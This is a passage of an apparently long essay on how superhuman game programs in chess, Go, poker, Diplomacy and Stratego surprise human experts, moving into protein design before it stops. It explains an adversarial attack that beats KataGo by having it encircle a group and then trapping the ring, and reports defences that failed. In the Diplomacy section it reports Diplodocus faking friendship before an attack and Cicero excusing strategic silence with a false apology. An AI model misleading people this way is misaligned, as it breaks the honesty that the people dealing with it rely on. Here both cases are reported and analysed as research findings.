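Amateurs rated about 600 points below the International Masters saw only the second version and found the short mate 63% of the time. So a familiar solution reduced the International Masters to roughly the level of players they would normally beat almost every time. The groups were small, and the grandmasters' perfect record may be partly luck, since a curve fitted to all the results gives an average grandmaster a 64% chance of success. But the pattern was similar in a second experiment, where players were simply told to find the best move in several ordinary tactical positions.

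The players who failed said, and believed, that they had looked for a shorter mate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe a follow-up that tracked the eyes of Candidate Masters working on the same problem. While these players thought they were considering alternatives, they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. The effect also persisted after its cause was removed. Players who had first seen the smothered mate took an average of 78 seconds to find the short mate in the second version, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who saw only that version.

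Habit hides a better move mainly when the habitual move is good enough, because the player then sees no problem that would prompt a second look. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave four problems to 17 experts and 17 novices. In one, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder, and none of the experts chose it.

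Before 2016, the whole of professional Go was in this situation. The game gives clear results, which normally helps experts develop sound intuitions, but professionals played only one another and had all learnt the same conventions. If a conventional move was slightly worse than some unknown alternative, both players made the same small mistake and neither lost more games because of it.

The 12 experts' guesses matter for anyone who asks experts how surprising a strategy would be. The experts had seen both solutions before they guessed, and they overestimated how well every group would do. One said, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this." Hindsight probably explains part of their error, but people are also poor judges of what a familiar idea will keep them from seeing.

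### How self-play gets past convention

The company DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, first learnt to imitate human players and then improved through self-play, that is, by playing against copies of itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and saw no human games at all. AlphaZero later applied the same approach to chess. In outline, the training repeats these steps:

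1. A neural network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search follows the more promising moves through many continuations, and revises the probabilities in the light of what it finds.
3. The program chooses a move from the revised probabilities, with some randomness so that it also tries unlikely moves, and plays the game out against itself.
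4. Training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the revised probabilities and the result of the game.
5. The adjusted network plays the next batch of games.

This procedure doesn't reward a move for being familiar. Human players do have a reason to favor familiar moves, because an unusual opening tends to fail at first. The player doesn't yet know how to follow it up, and can't easily tell whether the opening or the follow-up was at fault. A professional who tries it in tournaments may lose games for months. A program can lose with it thousands of times in training, with little consequence, while it learns the follow-up.

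Go players learn joseki, standard sequences for the corners of the board that people have refined over many centuries. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that in 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero discovered the joseki that humans play. He says it then dropped some of them in favour of variations that nobody knew, and that professionals now study those variations.

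A Go program with no access to human play arrived at the same corner sequences that human experts play, so those sequences were not arbitrary customs, and a professional could have foreseen much of what the program did. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's internal states, although it had never seen a human game. Self-play and centuries of human practice largely agree about these games, and the surprises come from where they differ.

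### Move 37

The best-known surprise came in the second game against Lee. On the 37th move, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Silver explains that players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Players usually object that such a move gives the opponent too much secure territory between the stone and the edge. Some players thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

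The often-quoted figure of one in ten thousand was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move. It comes from an account by Silver that *Wired* published just after the match. AlphaGo had learnt to make such estimates from human games. Its search then looked further ahead, and it played the move despite the low estimate.

At a probability of one in ten thousand, the move would have a surprisal of log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits, for an observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a strong human. An observer who expected it to break with convention might have given the move a higher probability. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is also a round number, and estimates of such rare events are hard to check.

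About 325 points on the board were empty, so someone who knew nothing about Go could have given each of them a probability of 1 in 325, for a surprisal of 8.3 bits. A model of human expertise gave this move about 30 times less probability than that. Any forecaster who concentrates on a few sensible moves has to give most points very little probability. If ten moves shared 99% of the probability, the remaining 315 would get about 1 in 31,500 each. Over a whole game, the human model would forecast far better than random guessing, but it would do badly on the moves where AlphaGo departed from human play.

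The move was plainly unforeseen. It is harder to say whether spectators also failed to recognise its value once they saw it, because they knew AlphaGo had played it and had reason to trust AlphaGo. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, watched from DeepMind's London office with a colleague, Lucas Baker, who was commenting on the game. In Lanctot's account for Dharna and colleagues, Baker was taken aback, paused, and then tried to work out the reason for the move. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be, unsure how the game would develop. This suggests that they couldn't tell by looking at the move whether it was good, though they didn't reject it either.

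AlphaGo won the game, but it made more than a hundred moves, so the win alone is weak evidence of how much this move contributed. The later opinion of Go players is better evidence. According to Silver, they now consider the move reasonable, and it has become part of their knowledge of the game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If experts can come to accept one strange move, they may also be able to learn the idea behind many such moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this by extracting chess ideas from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human play, then trying to teach them to four of the world's best players.

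A neural network turns a chess position into long lists of numbers, called activations, with one list for each layer of the network. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. To find such directions, they started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version presumably knew something there that the weaker one had not yet learnt. In each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred, along with some inferior lines that it had also examined, and solved this problem:

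minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here v is the concept vector, z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t steps of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ holds those after t steps of an inferior line. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position, so the constraint requires the preferred line to show at least as much of the concept as the inferior one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, so that the vector captures one idea instead of a mixture. An all-zero vector would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some margin between the two sides. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

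This produced a large number of vectors, many of which represented well-known ideas or fitted only a single position. The first filter kept the vectors that another program could learn. For each vector, Schut and colleagues collected more positions in which the same inequalities held. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

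The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between grandmasters through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human games along 7,857. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it more accurately no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

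The novelty test compares games, so it measures knowledge only indirectly. Grandmasters might understand an idea well but seldom get a chance to play it. The teaching experiment tests their knowledge more directly, because it began by measuring whether they could find the moves unaided.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but with no explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

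All four improved. Their scores, which the paper gives without names, rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, 4 to 7 out of 12, 3 to 5 out of 12, and 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they found 13 of 52 moves (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

If every puzzle were an independent trial, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred. The more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group, such as grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, or who studied unrelated lines. The players may simply have learnt that the puzzles had strange answers and started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters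 regularly look for unobvious moves.

The players' comments show that an expert can fail to foresee a move but explain it as soon as they see it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, invited Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position just enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later. Without that advance, the sacrifice loses. On seeing the line, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and explained what was wrong with the more natural one.

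In another puzzle, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance, but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move and stay a pawn ahead. AlphaZero's line allowed that reply because it would leave the rook badly placed. Similarly, in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else. These moves came closer to being unrecognised, because the players considered them and judged them inferior before they knew the answer.

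Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position. Human players learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety. AlphaZero gives less weight to the number of pieces it has, switches readily from one side of the board to the other, and does not try to win quickly. The grandmasters knew most of the individual ideas but had not expected to see them combined in those positions.

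### What people kept

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, all from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the program's own choice, and rated the move higher when the difference was smaller.

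By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Shin and colleagues also located the first move in each game that made its sequence different from that of every previous game in the collection. After 2016, this move tended to come earlier.

Before the programs arrived, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves by the same players at the same stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points. So for decades professionals were usually right to follow convention, because the new ideas people came up with on their own were worse on average and they had no source of better ones.

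Memorising the programs' openings can't account for all of the improvement in professionals' play. Shin and colleagues found that quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and among moves that players made just after an opponent had left the program's recommended path. It rose later in the opening too, although 99% of games have reached a sequence new to the records by move 21. One weakness of the study is that it uses KataGo to judge the moves, and many professionals now train with similar programs and may have picked up its biases along with its strengths. The study also compares two periods and has no group of professionals who went without the programs. Still, the timing and size of the change make a cause other than the programs unlikely.

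The remaining 40% of the moves matched KataGo's first choice. If professionals had predicted that KataGo would choose the same moves they did, they would have been right about two times in five, even though the program can beat any of them.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, studied whether people keep such strategies once the machine has gone. They gave 1,155 people a purpose-built puzzle in which participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each link. Someone who always took the best immediate reward could earn 200 points a move, or 2,000 in all. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach links worth 400 each, for a total of up to 2,650.

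The experiment had 30 separate populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were programs trained on 1,000 networks in about five minutes. From the second generation on, each player chose a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing that player's score but not whether it was a human or a machine. They watched and copied its moves, then faced new networks.

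In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. A dislike of losses made people explore less well than random choice would have, because they took paths with three losses less often. People learnt the strategy in every population with machines. Nine of the 15 populations still used it in the last generation, long after the programs were gone, and in each generation about 30% to 50% of players described it in their own words.

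This is strong evidence that people can keep an idea they would rarely have found themselves, but Brinkmann and colleagues had to design the puzzle carefully to get this result. In pilot versions, people either found the best strategy without help or could not learn the long, exact sequence of moves it required. The researchers conclude that a machine's strategy will last among people if it is hard to discover, easy to pass on and visibly better than the alternatives. Go and chess meet the third condition unusually well, because everyone can see who wins.

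### What learnability shows about the surprise

These results place most of the surprising strategies in Go and chess in the first of the three grades, since experts did not foresee them but could use and explain them after seeing examples. A smaller number were also unrecognised, as when grandmasters considered and rejected AlphaZero's move. Few of the documented cases remained unexplained, unlike the longest wins in the endgame tables, which specialists still cannot follow.

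However, the documented cases are a selected sample, so they do not show what share of a strong program's play people could learn. Schut and colleagues removed nearly all of their candidate concepts before any human saw them, partly to find ones that a learner could pick up. The ideas that professionals adopted from the programs were ones they could understand.

Learning an idea is different from knowing when it works. A grandmaster can learn that it sometimes helps to provoke a pawn move before retreating a bishop. Whether it helps in a given position may depend on whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later, and finding that out takes calculation. AlphaZero can calculate far more than any person, and people can't be taught to match it. This probably explains why players have learnt so much from the programs and still lose to them.

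### Weaker players who beat superhuman programs

In the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, Lee Sedol played move 78, which AlphaGo had given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played. AlphaGo replied badly, and Lee got his only win of the match. Although AlphaGo was the stronger player, it too had hardly explored some parts of the game.

Later work showed how large such gaps can be. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs can easily beat the program. In its most effective attack, the program lets KataGo surround a small group of the program's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and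 loses many stones at once.

People can learn this attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied it and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. A human spectator can easily see the threat to the ring many moves ahead, but the program neither anticipated the strategy nor detected it as it unfolded.

Self-play probably explains this weakness. KataGo learns by playing itself, and two strong copies would rarely build such a ring, because doing so means playing badly elsewhere. It therefore had little experience of these positions, much as human professionals had little of shoulder hits on the fifth line. Schut and colleagues mention related evidence that AlphaZero may go wrong when someone slightly changes a position.

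Vinge's Principle limits what a weaker player can predict, but these games show that a stronger player can be surprised too. Overall strength is an average over the positions that usually come up, so a player can be strong overall and still handle some region of the search space badly. Finding that region took a long, specialised search against a copy of the victim, so an ordinary amateur would be unlikely to find it by chance.

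The weakness has been hard to fix. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested three defences: training the program on hand-built examples of the attack, repeatedly training it against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

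## Hidden information and reasoning opponents in poker and Diplomacy

Chess and Go players can see the whole board, so when a program's move surprises them, they have missed something they could in principle have found. Poker players cannot see their opponents' cards, and a good opponent makes some decisions at random because any fixed habit would reveal those cards. A move can therefore be hard to predict because it is too deep for the observer to find or because the player chose it at random, and thinking harder helps only in the first case.

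### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who usually throws rock will lose to anyone who notices. The player can avoid this by rolling a die to choose each shape a third of the time. A plan that assigns probabilities to actions is called a mixed strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a fair two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, even to someone who knows the strategy. But the strategy may not win much either. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a poker program, points out that the die-roller only ties with someone who almost always throws rock.

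In rock-paper-scissors, an observer can match a perfect player's strength without being able to predict the player's throws. Anyone with a die can play perfectly, yet no one can guess a perfect opponent's throw more than a third of the time. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, an observer who plays perfectly can list every good move in advance. RandomBlue, the imaginary machine that drew its chess moves from an observer's forecasts, was much weaker than Deep Blue, but someone who draws rock-paper-scissors throws from the right probabilities plays exactly as well as the original player.

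Hidden information also makes good moves harder to work out. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a small game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Ann tosses a coin and only she sees the result. She can sell the coin, which earns her 50 cents if it landed heads and costs her 50 cents if it landed tails. Or she can ask Bob to guess, and then she pays him a dollar if he is right and he pays her a dollar if he is wrong. If Bob always guesses heads, Ann can average 75 cents a game. If he always guesses tails, she can average 25 cents. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, which holds her average to zero. If the two selling prices are swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same. His best choice therefore depends on what Ann could have earned by not asking him, whereas the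 best move in chess depends only on the current position and what can follow from it.

### A bet of 100 and a bet of 10,000

A simplified poker hand shows how mixing works. All the cards have been dealt and the pot holds P chips. The bettor has either a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and the caller doesn't know which. The bettor bets B chips. The caller can fold, which gives up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

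Suppose a fraction x of the bets are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B otherwise, so calling and folding are equally good when x(P + B) = (1 − x)B, which gives x = B/(P + 2B). The caller should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than this, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often. Suppose the caller calls a fraction c of the time. A bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses B otherwise, so it breaks even when (1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P/(P + B).

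The table compares two bets into a pot of 100. The third, fourth and fifth rows assume that the bettor has a winning hand half the time and always bets it.

| | Bet of 100 | Bet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bets that are bluffs | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| How often the caller calls | 50% | about 1% |
| Share of losing hands the bettor bluffs with | 50% | 99% |
| Bettor's average winnings per hand, in chips | 75 | 99.5 |
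| Standard deviation of those winnings | 97 | 998 |
| Caller's average profit per call if the share of bluffs is ten percentage points too high | 30 | 2,010 |

Suppose the bettor publishes this strategy. A caller facing the bet of 10,000 then knows that it is a bluff 49.8% of the time, which barely helps in guessing whether this one is. With the smaller bet, a spectator who can see the bettor's losing hand still cannot tell whether a bluff is coming, because the bettor bluffs with half of these hands. With the larger bet, the same spectator would predict a bluff and be right 99% of the time, so the caller's uncertainty comes almost entirely from the hidden cards.

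Surprisal can separate a player's randomness from an observer's ignorance. If a player takes action i with probability pᵢ and the observer's forecast gives it qᵢ, the observer's average surprisal is

Σ pᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first sum on the right remains even for someone who knows the strategy but cannot see the cards. The second is zero if the forecast is correct and grows as the forecast gets worse. Suppose a program makes an enormous bet in 10% of hands of a certain type, and a professional expects it in 0.1%. The professional's average surprisal is 1.00 bit per hand. Someone who knew the strategy would still average 0.47 bits of surprisal, so the other 0.53 come from not understanding how the program plays.

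### Libratus and the overbet

In January 2017 the program Libratus played 120,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em over 20 days against four professionals who specialised in the two-player form of the game. "No-limit" means that players can bet all their chips at any time. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand). It also beat each of the four individually. The professionals had reason to try hard, since $120,000 of their $200,000 prize money depended on how they did relative to one another.

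Less than two years earlier, professionals had beaten Claudico, a previous program from the same university, by 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015). A strong professional usually wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

Libratus developed its strategy by playing simulated hands against itself, without using records of human play. For each action, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its actual mix of actions, and it chose actions with more regret more often. Its average strategy over these hands moved towards an equilibrium of a simplified version of the game. During the match, it recalculated the later betting rounds in finer detail, and each night it calculated better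 replies to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, explains in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that they wanted a strategy other players could not beat even if they knew it.

The match partly tested this. In interview passages that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalls that the professionals received a log every evening of the cards Libratus had held in each hand. Players normally see an opponent's cards in about a third of hands. The professionals still lost, and Brown says people in the poker world had told the team they did not believe such a margin was possible.

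The size of some of Libratus's bets surprised the professionals most. According to Brown, people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes wondering whether Libratus had the best one or was bluffing.

Libratus chose this bet, called an overbet, from a menu of bet sizes that Brown and Sandholm had given it. Most were fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier programs had often used. Libratus worked out how often to make each bet and with which hands. Top players knew about overbets but, Brown says, ignored them because they associated them with bad players who bet everything for no reason. The association made sense, because overbets look terrible when people make them without the right balance of hands. As the last row of the table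 shows, a player who bluffs ten percentage points too often loses 30 chips per call with the ordinary bet and 2,010 with the huge one.

An expert can't judge an overbet from one hand, because its value depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. A chess grandmaster who sees AlphaZero's line can often check that it works, but a poker professional who sees a $10,000 bluff succeed learns very little, since a reckless amateur's bluff would look the same. The professionals' difficulty was therefore more in recognising the value of overbets than in foreseeing them, and it took thousands of hands, with the cards revealed, to change their minds.

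Brown says they left the match intending to overbet more, and that overbetting has since become much more popular at high stakes. His account is plausible, but he helped build the program and gives no figures for how common overbets were before and after. Equilibrium play more broadly has certainly spread. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026) calls "GTO" ("game theory optimal") part of everyday poker vocabulary, though it adds that many players could not define it.

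*Learning to Play* records that Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019. With more than two players, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose on average, because the others can hurt that player without helping themselves. Pluribus won anyway, perhaps because poker players have little opportunity to cooperate.

### Diplodocus and Cicero

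In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which let them build and keep armies and fleets. Players need allies to get far, but only one can win outright. They write their orders secretly and reveal them together, so a player may need to randomise to avoid being predictable. In the "no-press" version, also called Gunboat, players may not talk and can signal only through their moves.

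Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained the program Diplodocus at Meta to play no-press Diplomacy. They entered two variants, along with other programs, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 entrants with at least five games, the two variants ranked first and third. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, where an equal share would be about 14%. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

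A program called DORA, which had learnt by self-play with no human data, finished 32nd with 13%. In Go, the same kind of training produced a program that beat everyone. In Diplomacy, a player who ignores human conventions confuses possible allies, and the best strategy among copies of oneself may be a poor one among people. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore gave Diplodocus a penalty for straying from a model of human play. It chose its strategy π to maximise

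u(π) − λ D(π‖τ)

where u is its expected score, τ is the human model, D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For its own moves Diplodocus used a small λ, but on the first turn it used one a hundred times larger, so that its openings would look more human.

Diplodocus still surprised Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game with negotiation. Dharna and colleagues publish his recollections. As Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and attacked Scandinavia. This left its western border weak, and the plan would fail if France attacked. Zijlstra says most French players didn't attack because they didn't see a naval Germany as a threat. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, losing any chance to build new units, but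 it later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

It could also mislead people without words. In one game Zijlstra was Austria and Diplodocus was Italy. Diplodocus first occupied one of his home centres, then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his. These support orders had no military use and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

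Cicero had a surprising habit of going silent when it planned something a player would dislike. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was about to do. In these cases it generated honest candidate messages, but a separate filter rejected all of them as strategically harmful, so the player received nothing. On the next turn Cicero often apologised for not having seen the player's message in time, and people tended to forgive it unless it had already used that excuse on them. Zijlstra supposes that Cicero picked up the apology from human games, in which people often say this after a silence. If he is right, neither the silence nor the apology required a plan to deceive, though together they had the same effect as one.

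These stories come almost entirely from one person, who remembers the striking games and worked on one of the two programs. Nobody has published how often Diplodocus opened with a German navy or gave up its homeland, or how those games ended on average. The tournament scores are much stronger evidence that Diplodocus played well than these stories are for any explanation of why it did.

### Do people avoid these strategies because of the risk?

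Dharna and colleagues suggest that Diplodocus and Libratus surprised experts because reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success, favours whatever scores best on average, while people give extra weight to the worst outcome. On this account, the experts could have thought of such strategies but did not want to play them.

The German navy fits this explanation well. *The German Navy*, a Diplomacy website article that appears to predate Diplodocus by more than a decade, argues that a powerful fleet would greatly improve Germany's chances. Zijlstra thinks experienced players, including himself, could probably raise their average scores by adopting the program's opening. He still won't play it in full, saying, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game". He says people learn with experience to hang back until they see who is friendly, because this gives more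 consistent results. Money can't explain that preference in the tournament, because the organisers paid players by the hour. Zijlstra has adopted a milder version of the strategy, and when attacked he now heads for defensible areas such as Scandinavia instead of protecting his home centres. However, he gave his opinion of the opening's average score after seeing Diplodocus succeed, so it doesn't show what he would have said beforehand.

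Overbets fit this explanation less well. If professionals had avoided them only because they were risky, seeing Libratus use them should not have changed their play, since their taste for risk presumably didn't change in 20 days. Instead, they changed their opinion of the bet's average value. According to Brown, they had thought it was a bad bet, which is a mistake about poker rather than a preference.

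Risk may have helped the mistake persist. In the simplified hand, the bet of 10,000 earns about a third more than the bet of 100, but with ten times the standard deviation. A player who tried it would need more than 6,000 such hands for the improvement to reach two standard errors, and might lose a great deal of money first. In the puzzle experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, a dislike of losses likewise kept people from exploring the paths that led to the best strategy. So risk aversion can keep people from learning how well a risky strategy works, even if they can easily imagine it.

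The case of the abandoned English homeland remains unclear, because no one seems to have asked whether experts had considered the plan before. A blind test like the one described earlier could settle this if the experts estimated the average and spread of each plan's results. Experts who refuse to play a plan despite giving it a high average are avoiding risk, while those who give it a low average have misjudged it.

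### Play against the best humans in 2026

Programs have recently overtaken the best people in several games that hide far more information than poker does. A player in two-player Texas hold'em can hold 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, more than 10^33 arrangements are possible. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that overtook the best people after training that cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier industrial project had cost millions without reaching the top human level. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, which overtook the best people at Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to. *Superhuman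 AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports the same result for an online strategy game.

| Game | Program | Result against leading human players |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player no-limit hold'em | Libratus (2017) | Won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Six-player no-limit hold'em | Pluribus (2019) | Beat top professionals |
| No-press Diplomacy | Diplodocus (2022) | First and third in a tournament, but not conclusively better than the best humans |
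| Fog of War chess | Obscuro (2025) | 16 wins and 4 losses against the top-ranked player |
| Stratego | Ataraxos (2025) | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against the most decorated player |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent (2026) | 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

The Stratego result is especially convincing because the human, Pim Niemeijer, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because strong play requires so much randomisation. Stratego has no dice, so the players supply the randomness themselves. This makes both the stronger player's moves and the winner of a particular game harder to predict.

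In practice, strong programs may randomise less than their calculations recommend. Obscuro randomises among at most three moves, and only when it judges this to be safe. In a 1,000-game match it scored 70% against a version of itself without these limits. Cutting out rarely chosen actions also seemed to help an early version of Libratus against another program, though the difference was within the margin of error. Brown and Sandholm warn that cutting these actions makes a program more predictable and so easier for an adapting opponent to exploit. The top Fog of War player had only one night between two days of play to study Obscuro, and might have found more to exploit with more time.

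General-purpose language models play poker more predictably than specialised programs do. Provost and colleagues had several of them play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a specialised poker program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck, while the much older GPT-4 lost 136. The models varied their play too little. For example, when GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards appeared, it nearly always had one of the very best hands, so an alert opponent could fold. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so these losses don't include what an opponent that did adapt could gain from the models' predictability.

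Written advice helps models play poker better. When Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave models a detailed set of poker rules to guide their choices in *PokerSkill*, GPT-5.5 lost only 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands to the same program.

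## Partly unknown causes in protein design

The rules of Go, chess and poker are completely known, so an expert who misses a strategy has failed to work out what those rules allow. People have had to discover the rules that govern engineering and medicine, and some are still unknown. Proteins are the molecules that carry out most of the functions in living cells, and protein design is the invention of new ones. It is a good domain for studying how much unknown rules matter, because designers usually report how many molecules they tested and how many worked.

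### Three kinds of ignorance

An observer may not know a law of nature that a strategy relies on, as with the medieval observer and the air conditioner. They may know all the relevant laws but be unable to compute their consequences. Or they may not know what else is present where the strategy has to work, such as inside a living cell.

Unknown physical laws are probably a minor problem in protein design. Proteins consist of ordinary atoms at ordinary temperatures, which quantum mechanics describes extremely well. However, no computer can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for the thousands of atoms in a protein and the water around it. Nobody can compute all the consequences of the rules of Go either, but a Go program can apply those rules exactly to any sequence of moves it examines. A protein designer cannot apply quantum mechanics exactly to even one candidate protein. Every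 simulation is an approximation, so designers can only be sure what a molecule does by making it and measuring it.

A new protein's surroundings in a living cell are also partly unknown. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory, and did not know what 149 of them did. Researchers have since explained some of these. A human cell has about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so nobody can list everything a new protein will encounter there.

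### What a protein designer has to get right

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which cells use 20 kinds. The chain's folded shape depends on the order of its amino acids, and the protein's function depends largely on that shape. With 20 choices at each position, a chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, the roughly 10^130 mentioned earlier. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

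Designers often want a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target, for example to block a hormone. Enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions, are harder to design. To react, molecules have to pass through a strained, high-energy arrangement called the transition state. The active site is the part of an enzyme that makes this arrangement easier to reach.

The speed of a reaction is proportional to e^(−G/RT), where G is the energy needed to reach the transition state, R is a constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, reducing G by 1.4 kilocalories per mole makes the reaction ten times faster. A single hydrogen bond, one of the weak attractions that hold a protein in shape, contributes roughly that much to the protein's stability. To predict an enzyme's speed to within a factor of ten, a designer would need to calculate G to within about the energy of one hydrogen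 bond, and an enzyme may contain hundreds of these bonds.

### From a target to a molecule

*De novo and scaffold-based design of GDF15 binders for cancer cachexia diagnostics* gives the numbers for a typical search. GDF15 is a hormone that contributes to cachexia, the severe wasting that many cancer patients suffer. The steps were these:

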